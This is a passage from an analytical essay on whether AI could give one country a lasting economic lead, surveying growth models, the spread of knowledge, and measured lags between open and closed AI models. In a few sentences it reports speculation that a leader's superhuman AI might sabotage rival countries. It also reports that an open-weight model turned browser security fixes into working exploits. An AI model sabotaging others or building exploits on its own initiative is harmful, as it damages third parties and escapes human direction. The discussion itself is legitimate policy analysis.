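Even if AI research did accelerate, a country's output might not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. AI could become superhuman at tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code, while improving slowly at running a hospital or a building site. The leading country could then extend its lead in AI without its GDP growing faster than other countries'.

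The economic loop matters most for Davidson's argument because it makes a larger economy grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower than the software loop. So far, it also doesn't depend much on a country's own output, because AI companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment, which can come from any country. A smaller country could therefore finance a large AI industry as long as capital can cross borders.

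### Growth figures and forecasts

National growth figures show no sign of acceleration. The IMF's forecasts for 2027 put American growth below the world average and Chinese growth at about half its 2008–2017 rate. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

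Forecasts for later decades differ mainly because people disagree about how much work AI will do. ChatGDP reports that most mainstream economists expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, while some people in the AI industry, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, predict growth of 10% to 20% a year or more after full automation.

Researchers who have studied explosive growth directly have usually given it a substantial chance, though not a high one. In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Davidson put the probability that advanced AI would drive explosive growth this century at 10% or more. He based this on a more than 30% chance that human-level AI would arrive early enough, and a more than one in three chance of explosive growth if it did. He also gave at least a 25% chance that world growth would slow until output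 doubled only about every 50 years. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and warned against placing much confidence in that number.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, economists and people with a strong record of accurate predictions how fast the economy would grow if AI progressed rapidly. According to ChatGDP, the AI experts expected about 5% a year in 2050, and the other two groups expected less. A leader growing at 5% a year would take well over a century to reach 90% of world output, even if everyone else kept growing at 3%.

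## A two-bloc model of when a lead lasts

The leader's growth could accelerate without widening its lead, because the follower's growth might accelerate just as fast. Sytsma's RAND report therefore models the gaps between two blocs directly. In the report, a first-mover advantage is a temporary head start, even if it is large. A decisive economic advantage can start from a small lead that feedbacks keep widening, though it could end if the feedbacks changed.

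### Four gaps between two blocs

In the model, both blocs make the same single good with the Cobb-Douglas function, and AI workers can replace people in every task. Four gaps separate the leader from the follower:

- the technology gap, in how much each worker, human or AI, produces;
- the deployment gap, in how much labour a bloc has per head once its AI workers count as labour;
- the hardware gap, in the chips, data centres and power available to run AI;
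- the capital gap, in all other machines and buildings per head.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the blocs. A gap of 0 means parity, 0.7 means a twofold lead, 2.3 a tenfold lead and 4.6 a hundredfold lead. With logarithms, the gaps simply add up to the gap in income, meaning output per head:

income gap = α × capital gap + (1 − α) × (technology gap + deployment gap)

Sytsma sets α, capital's share of income, at 0.3. If the leader's technology and deployment together put it ten times ahead, its income per head is at first five times the follower's, and rises to ten times once the leader also has ten times as much capital per head.

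Three equations give the yearly change in the other gaps:

change in technology gap = φ + λx × technology gap + β × usable deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ξ + ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap − τ × hardware shortfall

change in hardware gap = ψ + μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

The usable deployment gap is the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap, because a bloc learns only from AI that it runs. The hardware shortfall is the amount by which the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, or zero if hardware is plentiful. φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start, which lasts for a set time and then fades. The other coefficients are constant.

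| Coefficient | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast copying shrinks the technology gap (below zero), or how fast better AI widens it (above zero) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| β | How much a bloc's technology improves from using AI widely | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| λz | How fast the follower catches up in using AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
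| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much of an income lead goes into more hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| λh | How fast the follower catches up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |

A coefficient of −0.14 closes half of a gap in about five years if nothing else affects it. Sytsma bases the range for λz on the spread of smartphones, which took four years to go from 10% to 50% of people, and the range for λh on the years it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The range for μ runs from roughly today's spending on cloud computing, a few tenths of a percent of GDP, to a wartime effort of 10% of GDP. He has no data for β and ρ, so he sets their ranges from no effect to a very strong one.

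### When the gap closes and when it widens

If hardware is plentiful, only technology and deployment determine whether a lead lasts. The gap closes if two conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > β × ρ

When both λx and λz are negative, their product measures how quickly the follower catches up. The product β × ρ measures the strength of a loop in which wider use improves the leader's technology and better technology leads to wider use.

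A lead can therefore grow in two ways. In what Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion, λx is above zero, meaning that better AI speeds up the development of still better AI by more than copying helps the follower. The second condition then fails whatever the other values are, because λz is always negative in the simulations. In what he calls the development flywheel, λx is below zero, but a lead can still grow when use and learning reinforce each other faster than the follower catches up.

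When the gap widens, the logarithm of the ratio between the blocs grows by a constant percentage each year, so the ratio itself grows faster than exponentially. Each time the logarithm doubles, the ratio is squared, going from 2 to 4, then 16, then 256.

Hardware limits slow the flywheel down. Once the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, better technology no longer leads directly to wider use. The leader first has to earn more, spend part of the extra income on hardware, run more AI and learn from it. That loop is usually weaker, since μ is at most 0.1 while ρ can be as high as 1. When hardware is short and capital adjusts quickly, a lead that copying would otherwise erode closes if

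λx × (λh + μ) > β × μ

as long as μ is smaller than the rate at which the hardware gap closes. But the follower is short of hardware too, and it has less income to spend on it. If the leader reinvests enough, the shortage that slows its growth also keeps the follower from catching up. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat.

His four example cases show the difference. The last two columns below come from applying his equations to his values, with fast capital, after the head start has ended.

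| Case | λx | β × ρ | Income gap (log) if hardware is plentiful | Income gap (log) if hardware is short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall: larger AI models stop bringing big gains | −0.25 | 0.005 | halves in 4 years | halves in 3 years |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.08 | doubles in 5 years | halves in 32 years |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.81 | doubles in 1 year | doubles in 4.5 years |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.10 | 0.01 | doubles in 5 years | does not arise |

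In the stable-gap case, the hardware limit stops the lead from growing, but the follower then needs decades to close half the gap. In the flywheel case, the leader reinvests a large part of its extra income, so the limit only slows it. With these values, the leader pulls ahead about as fast as in the intelligence explosion, even though its technology keeps leaking to the follower.

Capital matters less. In the fast version, the capital gap immediately matches the gap in technology and deployment. In the slow version, it moves gradually towards the income gap:

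change in capital gap = δ × (income gap − capital gap)

Here δ is the rate at which capital wears out, between 7% and 12% a year. At 10%, half of the adjustment takes about ten years. The slow adjustment delays the income gap but cannot close a technology gap that is widening by itself. When hardware is short, capital becomes part of the reinvestment loop because it raises the income that pays for hardware, but the inequality for a hardware moat is the same whether capital adjusts slowly or quickly.

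### The simulations

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. He combined head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months with fast and slow capital, and did 500 runs for each combination. He drew the coefficients at random from ranges in which every value was equally likely. How far the leader's technology pulled ahead during the head start was also random. In the middle of the range, it would be about 65% ahead after a year, and at the top it would be about seven times ahead after two years.

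He defined extreme dominance as a 100-fold gap in income per head. A leader starting from parity would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that gap in 20 years.

| Head start | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital | Gap closes, fast capital | Gap closes, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% | 20% | 24% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% | 20% | 22% |
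| 12 months | 57% | 46% | 21% | 20% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% | 22% | 20% |

A longer head start makes a 100-fold gap more common but has almost no effect on how often the gap closes. The conditions for closing depend only on the coefficients, so a head start affects how far the leader gets in 20 years but not whether the gap widens or narrows.

In the remaining runs, the gap was widening but had not reached 100-fold. Sytsma also counts these as decisive economic advantages, but after 20 years the leader's income per head was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. A follower that close could probably still recover, so the 100-fold runs fit his verbal definition better.

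Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx, meaning that AI improved itself. Another 80 reached it through reinvestment in hardware, and only two through the development flywheel alone. The flywheel rarely lasts because a leader that uses more and more AI soon runs short of hardware. Sytsma reports a median time to the 100-fold gap of about 10 years with self-improving AI and about 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

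### What the follower could do

Sytsma then tested two responses, each starting when the leader's income per head reached five times the follower's. In what he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, which slows the leader's research and hardware production. In ecosystem containment, the follower uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

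Strong denial prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of cases where the lead came from accumulation, and weak denial did so in 30%. Where AI improved itself, strong denial prevented the gap in 12% of cases and weak denial in 3%. When the gap still opened, strong denial delayed it by an average of 6.9 years in the accumulation cases and 1.3 years in the self-improvement cases. Strong containment prevented the gap in 19% of the accumulation cases and 1% of the self-improvement cases. The accumulation figures come from only about 80 runs.

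Sytsma concludes that weak measures taken early work better than strong ones taken late. This fits the self-improvement cases best. In those cases, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if it started early. In the accumulation cases, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points.

The difference between the two kinds of case depends partly on how strong the modeled policies are. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, while the simulations draw values as high as 0.5. It can therefore turn self-improvement into catch-up only where λx was already below 0.06, which is 12% of the positive range. A policy that cut off most of the leader's computing power might do much more, but the follower could adopt one only if it or its allies supplied something the leader could not replace.

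### From income per head to world output

With a 100-fold gap in income per head, the leader would produce 99% of world output if the two blocs had equal populations, but less if it had fewer people. If the leader has 4% of the world's people and the follower is everyone else, the leader produces 4 × 100 = 400 units to the follower's 96, or about 81% of the total. A leader with 17% of the world's people, about China's share, would produce 95%.

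These shares apply only if the follower bloc includes every other country. We could infer little about the leader's share from a 100-fold gap over one rival if other rich countries grew along with the leader.

The fivefold gap at which the follower responds is also smaller than it sounds. A country with 4% of the world's population and five times everyone else's income per head produces about 17% of world output. At market exchange rates, American income per head is already about seven and a half times the average of other countries. The model starts from parity, so its fivefold gap has to represent an advantage that AI adds to existing differences.

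### How far the ranges decide the result

About half of the simulated leads reached a 100-fold gap, but that share is not an estimate of the real probability. Sytsma draws λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws are positive and produce a widening gap by construction. He describes the results as patterns across many assumptions, not as a forecast.

The result depends mainly on what one believes about λx. Of the 4,000 draws, about 2,500 should have a positive λx, and 1,942 of those, or roughly 78%, reached a 100-fold gap. About 5% of the other 1,500 did. Someone who thought self-improving AI had only a 10% chance of widening the technology gap, but accepted the other ranges, would therefore put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13%.

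The upper limit of λx comes from a short calculation. Sytsma starts from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he cites for the speed of software progress in AI and for how much automated research might raise it. Software progress is now about equal to doubling the available computing power every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms. If automation made progress four times as fast, the leader would gain 3 × 1.4 a year more than before. He assumes that half of this matters for technology in the wider economy, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains as a lead after others copy what they can:

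0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

The two fractions are assumptions. If only a tenth of the extra speed remained, the limit would be about 0.2, and about 40% of the draws would be positive.

He also uses the number incorrectly. His calculation gives the amount by which the technology gap grows each year, but the equation multiplies λx by the gap itself. Suppose the leader's technology starts 2.7 times as good as the follower's, a gap of 1. If the gap grew by 0.5 a year, the leader's technology would be about 33 times as good after five years. With a λx of 0.5, and nothing else acting on the gap, it would be nearly 200,000 times as good. The upper end of the range therefore implies far faster divergence than the evidence behind it supports.

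Cunningham and colleagues estimate the software feedback at 0.6, which suggests that λx is negative. At that strength, a bloc with better algorithms but the same staff and computing power would improve by a smaller percentage each year than the follower, so the gap would narrow even without copying. They note that a strengthening feedback can pass the threshold of one and later weaken as shortages of people, data or computing power appear. Sytsma keeps his coefficients fixed for 20 years. He notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, the gap would become very large but stay finite instead of widening forever.

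His assumption that AI can replace people in every task matters too. In an appendix, he lets AI replace people only partly and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible. He also finds that extra AI workers eventually count almost in full, but this holds only if the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is above one. Below one, people would become the bottleneck, and the loops through deployment would fade. A leader could then stay ahead only through better technology.

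The model also leaves out most of the ways countries affect each other. The two blocs do not trade goods, and there is no third country that could sell chips to the follower or AI services to both. Sytsma says trade might narrow or widen the gap, and that followers might have less reason to develop their own AI if they could buy the leader's.

He may also have set the speed of copying too low. At his fastest rate, −0.30, copying closes half of a technology gap in 2.3 years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that might agree to pause AI development. In that model, copying closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap every month, or half in six and a half months. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its early progress from copying. It still needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. With as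 much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

Gan chose the copying rate to match a scenario and did not measure it, and his scale for AI ability differs from the technology gap in the RAND model. The comparison still shows that the outcome depends heavily on copying. In the development flywheel with a hardware shortage, the gap doubles every four and a half years, but with Gan's copying rate it would slowly shrink.

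## Which knowledge can be kept inside a country

For the RAND model, Sytsma drew the speed of copying at random from a wide range. But economists were studying how knowledge spreads long before AI, and they have explained why some techniques cross borders within a few years while others stay where they began for generations.

### Why ideas differ from machines

In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) sorts goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents someone else's, and non-rival if any number of people can use it at once. A lathe is rival, but the drawings for it are not, because a thousand factories can work from copies. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Excludability depends on both the good itself and the law. For example, the owner of a computer program can encrypt it or rely on a law against copying.

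Skill is also knowledge, but like a machine, it can be in only one place at a time. Romer compares the ability to add with a design. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and each person's skill is lost when they die, whereas a design outlives its inventor and costs almost nothing to copy.

Because designs are non-rival, production has increasing returns, meaning that doubling every input more than doubles output. Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineers' time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer's text has trillions, evidently a slip.) A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the output without any more design work. If the firm had also spent twice as long on the design and produced a 30-megabyte drive, the two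 factories would make 6 million megabytes, three times the original amount from twice the inputs.

Increasing returns also make research hard to pay for. If competition pushed the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, sales would cover the factory and the workers but leave nothing to pay the engineers who designed it. Firms that do research for profit therefore need some power to shut out imitators.

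Patents give only partial control over knowledge. In Romer's example, someone who patents a widget can stop others from making widgets, but other inventors can read the patent application and use what they learn to design something else. A patent also applies only where a government enforces it. Secrecy can protect the underlying knowledge as well, but it works better for a process inside a factory than for a product that a rival can buy and take apart. It also keeps a firm's findings from other researchers in its own country.

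### The area over which ideas flow

In Romer's model, researchers add to a stock of designs that all of them can use:

new designs per year = δ × H × A

In Romer's model, the stock of designs grows at the rate δ × H, where H is the number of skilled people doing research and δ measures how productive they are. Growth therefore depends on how many researchers share one stock of ideas, not on total population. This is why Romer thought that a large home market in China or India could not replace contact with the rest of the world.

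He compares two identical countries that have always been isolated with the same two countries fully joined. Joining doubles the number of skilled people who share a stock of ideas, and a larger fraction of them work in research. Suppose machines, skilled work and unskilled work each earn a third of income from production, and savers discount the future at 4% a year and have logarithmic utility. If each country grew at 2% a year in isolation, the joined economy would grow at 6.4%, and the share of skilled people in research would rise from 18% to 29%.

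That effect is probably too large. Romer assumed that ideas don't get harder to find, and wrote that recent history gave no evidence that they do. A later estimate by Bloom and colleagues, which Erdil and Besiroglu use, suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. If so, joining two countries still makes both permanently richer, but they grow faster only for a while.

If the two countries sold each other machines but their researchers could not learn from each other, each country would use more kinds of machine and have a higher income. In Romer's model, each country's growth rate would stay the same, because trade would raise the rewards for research and for other skilled work equally. Rivera-Batiz and Romer argued in 1991 that growth speeds up when researchers in each country can build on the other's findings.

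Kremer (1993) tested the link between population and ideas over a much longer period. He reasoned that for most of history, better technology led to more people rather than higher incomes. If each person is equally likely to invent something and everyone can use the invention, a larger population grows faster. His formula for population has the same form as Davidson's formula for output. World population growth did speed up, from less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC to 0.037% from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and 0.073% from then until 1600.

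Around 10,000 BC, rising seas at the end of the last ice age flooded the land bridges and almost ended contact between the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. This created something close to an experiment. If ideas spread within each region but not between them, the largest region should have advanced fastest.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
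|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

Kremer ranks the technology of the four inhabited regions around 1500 in the same order as their land area, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. According to the account he follows, the Tasmanians had no boomerangs, no stone tools with handles and no way to make fire, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

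Four regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate, soil and the plants and animals that people could domesticate. Kremer's model, fitted to the Old World, predicts only about a sixth of the population density he reports for the Americas.

A later study, *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, found that at the time of early European contact, islands with small populations had simpler tools. Two earlier quantitative tests had found no such pattern, but they covered peoples living on continents and had no data on how much contact those peoples had with their neighbours.

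In Kremer's comparison, the region that pulled ahead contained many states that learned from one another. This matters for a leader that wants to keep its discoveries to itself, because if it has a quarter of the world's researchers and the other countries go on sharing ideas, it will be leaving the larger pool of researchers for the smaller one.

### Ideas that stay at home and ideas that leak

*Technology and Trade* (Grossman and Helpman, 1994) compares a world in which every researcher can use every discovery with one in which discoveries help only researchers in the same country. When discoveries are shared, all countries' productivity grows at the same rate, and faster than it would in isolation. A country that starts with more inventions has only a temporary advantage in exports. In the long run, the countries with the most skilled people relative to other workers specialise in research.

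In the second world, an early lead can grow without limit. Suppose two countries are the same size, but country A has done slightly more research. The cost of an invention is the wage times a constant, divided by the country's own stock of knowledge. If wages are equal, inventions cost less in A, so A does all the research. A's stock of knowledge then grows while B's stays the same, which makes A's cost advantage larger the next year. If the two had never traded, B would have kept inventing as fast as A.

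This doesn't necessarily hurt the people of B. As long as both countries still make ordinary goods, their wages are equal and their people can buy the same products at the same prices. But if demand for high-technology goods is large enough, A's wages rise above B's, and B can end up worse off than it would have been without trade.

Even in this world the first country doesn't always win, because B may have more skilled people or simply be larger. If B is behind but much bigger than A and has lower wages, it will produce all the ordinary goods and may still have enough workers left to do more research than A. This is another reason to doubt that a small country with a few months' lead could outgrow the world.

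Grossman and Helpman think the truth is probably somewhere between these two worlds, with ideas reaching foreigners later than they reach people at home. They summarise a 1979 model by the economist Paul Krugman that has this feature. A group of rich countries, the North, invents new products, and poorer countries, the South, learn to make each of them after a delay of random length. In the long run, both regions make a constant share of all products, and the wage gap stops changing:

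North's wage / South's wage = [(g / τ) × (South's workers / North's workers)]^(1/σ)

Here g is the yearly growth in the number of products, and τ is the share of the North's exclusive products that the South learns to make each year. The elasticity σ measures how easily one product can replace another. The table applies the formula to a leader with a quarter of the world's workers and sets σ at 2.

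| New products per year (g) | Exclusive products that others learn to make per year (τ) | Leader's wage relative to others' | Leader's share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 1.2 | 29% |
| 30% | 10% | 3 | 50% |
| 30% | 60% | 1.2 | 29% |
| 30% | 0.12% | 27 | 90% |

If the leader invents six times as fast and others learn no faster than before, its share of output rises from 29% to 50%. If others also learn six times as fast, its share doesn't change. To reach 90%, the leader would have to keep almost everything secret, with others learning to make only about one in 800 of its exclusive products each year. When products are hard to replace (σ close to 1), the leader could reach 90% even if others learned to make about one in 30 each year.

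The number of workers is fixed in this model, so the table shows only what a lead in ideas could do. A leader that could also build workers would have a second way to grow, but its ideas alone would not get it to 90% unless they hardly leaked.

Keeping ideas inside the country could also slow the leader's growth. In a 2014 model by Grossman and Helpman, each country's research partly benefits the others, and long-run growth rises everywhere when more knowledge leaks from any country to any other.

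*Idea Flows, Economic Growth, and Trade* (Alvarez, Buera and Lucas, 2013) assumes that people get new ideas from those they do business with or compete against. In this model, shutting a country out of trade slows its productivity growth, with large long-term effects, while smaller trade costs have only moderate effects. This suggests that ordinary tariffs would do little to stop other countries from learning. The leading country would have to cut off most of its trade, and would lose its own contact with foreign producers.

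### What the measurements show

Coe and Helpman, in *International R&D spillovers* (1995), estimated how much a country's productivity depends on its own research and on foreign research. They found that foreign research is associated with higher productivity at home, and more strongly in countries that are more open to trade. Part of this association may come from other differences between open and closed economies.

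Research from the same years shows that this learning is slow and incomplete. Grossman and Helpman cite Lichtenberg (1992), who rejected the hypothesis that research results reach every country fully and at once. Jaffe and colleagues (1993) found that less knowledge from research spreads to places farther from its source, at least for some time. Eaton and Kortum (1994) found that technology spreads considerably faster within countries than between them. Distance and borders would therefore give a leading country some advantage even if it kept nothing secret.

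The broadest evidence comes from Comin and Mestieri (2018), who measured how 25 technologies spread across 139 countries over about two centuries. They separated when a technology arrived in a country from how widely people there came to use it. The lag in arrival has shrunk over time. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years after.

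The gap between countries in how widely people use a technology has grown, however. Smartphones are fairly cheap, yet it took about 15 years for half the people in sub-Saharan Africa to have one. Output depends on how widely people use a technology, so the year it first arrives can understate how far behind a country is. This is one reason Latham-Proença sets his lag at ten years, longer than these recent arrival lags.

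These lags are between poor countries and rich ones, so they are much weaker evidence of how soon Germany, Japan or China could follow the United States, or the United States could follow China.

### Why catching up often stops short

Catch-up growth comes from adopting techniques that other countries already use. It can be faster than growth at the technological frontier, because copying a design costs less than inventing it. Since any number of countries can use the same design at once, every poor country could in principle grow this way, yet many have not caught up.

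One obstacle to the spread of knowledge is the skill needed to use it. In Romer's model, a country with too few skilled people does no research and doesn't grow. Much skill is also tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't fully write it down, so it spreads when they move or train others in person. Kremer's account of ancient Britain fits this. The sea cut Britain off from the continent around 5500 BC. Farming came only around 4000 BC, with settlers from Europe, and metalworking around 2300 BC, with immigrants from the Low Countries. Much later, when Britain led the world in industry, its bans on exporting machines could keep the machines in the country, but workers could still take some of their knowledge abroad.

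Institutions are another obstacle to the spread of technology. Romer (2010), in *Which Parts of Globalization Matter for Catch-up Growth?*, argues that both technologies and rules cross borders, and that the two interact. He asks why private firms have spread mobile telephones successfully but not safe municipal water. Engineers everywhere know how to clean water, so the likely explanation is that a phone company can build its own masts and charge each customer, whereas a water system needs a city government that can set prices, collect payments and maintain the pipes for decades.

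Machines also need other equipment around them. Garg, Crosta and Baier had a language model judge each task under both American and local conditions. In low-income countries, 43.2% of the cases were tasks they classed as open to automation under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. They point to a lack of machinery and digital records, and also to work that depends on local knowledge and trusted relationships.

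Latham-Proença shows how such obstacles turn into a delay in years. A firm automates a task when a machine does it more cheaply than a person. If machines get cheaper at a steady rate, a country where they are less competitive reaches that point later:

lag in years = h × log₂(cost disadvantage)

Here h is the number of years it takes for the cost of machines to halve. The cost disadvantage is the cost of a machine relative to a worker in the follower, divided by the same ratio in the leader. Expensive loans, unreliable power and a shortage of engineers all increase it. Low wages also increase it, but by less than the full wage gap. In Latham-Proença's example, an accountant in Malawi earns about a thirtieth of what an accountant in Seattle earns, but also processes fewer accounts a year.

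If machine costs halve every three years, a country with a tenfold disadvantage will automate about ten years after the leader. A rich rival with a 1.5-fold disadvantage would follow in less than two years. If costs halved every year, the country with the tenfold disadvantage would lag by a little over three years and the rich rival by about seven months. Faster progress in machines shortens this kind of delay, although each month of delay matters more when the leader is growing faster.

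Technology also spreads faster when people only need to use it than when they need to make it. Someone can use a phone without knowing how to make its chips, so phones spread quickly while chipmaking stays with a few firms. A leading country is most likely to keep techniques that depend on experienced teams, specialised suppliers and equipment that takes years to build. Published research and finished products are much harder to hold back. Full automation could weaken the protection that tacit skill gives, because a rival with a machine's software and enough chips to run it could copy the machine's skill without years of training.

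## How fast other countries could copy an automating leader

Economists have measured how quickly people copy techniques, but followers might catch up much sooner if AI systems did the copying. Davidson and Kokotajlo discussed this after the Forethought essay came out, and disagreed mainly about what kind of AI the followers would have.

### Copying at human speed and at machine speed

Davidson expects new techniques to spread from the leading country through ordinary business. In the Forethought essay he gives the example of o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The announcement included a graph of how o1 improved with more computing per answer, and he thinks this was enough to make similar models much easier to build. Foreign customers who buy access to a company's AI can also train their own models on its answers. He thinks no government could stop other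 countries from getting a few of the leader's chips, phones and robots and taking them apart.

He also expects much of the new technology to start out abroad, because American AI companies would sell their advice to foreign manufacturers. Foreign factories would then build many of the first advanced robots, and those robots would build the next generation there.

Kokotajlo replied that leaks, spying and the study of foreign products all happen at a human pace. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times as fast, foreign engineers would still need about as long as before to take apart a new product, work out how it was made and start making their own, and by then the product would be obsolete. He also expects fewer leaks, because AI systems would replace the people who know the secrets. A foreign government can't place a human spy among AI systems in a data centre, and he thinks the leader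 could control its AI systems more easily than an industry's employees.

Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he thought most techniques spread because companies sell products and publish results. He also saw no reason why AI that made inventing 100 times as fast would speed up copying by less, since someone copying a product does the same kind of design work as its inventor but starts with more clues.

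Kokotajlo had imagined a leader with superhuman AI and followers with only human engineers, while Davidson had assumed the followers had powerful AI too. Kokotajlo then agreed that if Germany, France and Brazil had equally capable AI, technology might spread almost 100 times as fast.

The table shows how much this matters, assuming that people need three years to copy a product and that the leader's research runs at 100 times today's pace.

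| Follower's research speed | Time to copy the product | Leader's progress in that time, in years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 3 years | 300 |
| 10 times today's | 3.6 months | 30 |
| 100 times today's | 11 days | 3 |

Kokotajlo used *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, to estimate how far behind a rival would be. In the scenario, when the leading AI project reaches 100 times the normal pace, a project six months behind has not yet matched the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead in such a scenario might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He accepted that Germany might well copy too slowly if it relied on Chinese AI that was six months behind.

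He doubts that such a gap would last. Once better software stopped bringing large gains, followers would soon have roughly equal AI, and if building factories and robots still took years, they could use that time to copy the leader. Kokotajlo expects AI progress and factory building to overlap, so the leader would already have more than half of world output, weighted by its usefulness for further growth. He also thinks a leader with superhuman AI would find ways to slow its rivals, perhaps by sabotage. Davidson said this was probably Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

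Followers might also rent the leader's AI. If several American companies sold equally good systems, a German manufacturer could buy help with copying American products. A single AI company that had designed those products itself would refuse to help. But if it sold AI services to American manufacturers instead of designing products, it would profit from serving their German competitors too, unless the government stopped it.

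A follower's AI has already worked from clues on a small scale. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish these fixes before users receive the updates, and each fix gives some idea of the flaw it repairs. However, this was a software task that required no factory.

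### How far behind the followers' AI is now

Most measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them, with open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, noted that all the open models attracting attention over the past year had come from China, while earlier ones came mostly from Meta. How far open models lag behind closed ones is therefore also a rough measure of how far China lags.

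Epoch AI has measured this lag several times, using its general index of AI ability and some narrower tests. Its separate comparison, *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*, covers all Chinese models since 2023. In July 2026 AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, published its first comparison of open and closed models, which covered hacking skills. The Decoder reported the results in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

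| Who measured it, and when | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking skills | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open and closed models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
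| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months |

The tests differ too much to show whether the lag is growing or shrinking, but every estimate is well under a year. Some other countries with their own models are not far behind either. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2025 Microsoft report that found that only seven countries had models among the world's top 200. The last of the seven, Israel, was 11 months behind the United States. Countries without good models of their own can download models made elsewhere.

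The lag may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models* found a gap almost twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers cannot train on, as on public tests. But it adds that the outside companies running the open models for these tests may have made them perform worse.

Release dates can also make a lead look smaller than it is. According to Fast Company Middle East, Z.ai released GLM-5, a model much like Anthropic's Opus, within a week of Anthropic's own release. But on Epoch AI's index, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 and GLM-5 scored 146.6, slightly below OpenAI's o3, which had come out ten months earlier. All these comparisons cover only released models. Kokotajlo expects a leading company to keep its best AI for itself and sell the second best, which would hide part of its lead.

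A lag in months also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 defines the backward-looking gap as how long ago the leader could do what the follower can do now, and the forward-looking gap as how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. The two gaps are equal when leader and follower improve at the same steady pace. But suppose the follower starts three months behind and keeps to the old pace while the leader makes a year's ordinary progress in three months. The follower would still be three months behind looking backward, but a year behind looking forward. All the lags in the table are backward-looking, so they could stay short for some time after a leader had begun to pull away.

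Followers have stayed close with much less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu, the maker of GLM, combined. Epoch AI estimates that training the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored nearly as well as GPT-5 six months later. Followers need less computing partly because algorithms have improved, and may also benefit from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Google has long complained that other companies send its models huge numbers of prompts to collect their answers. But distillation doesn't explain every close follower, and Fast Company Middle East says nothing suggests that GLM-5 drew on Anthropic's Opus.

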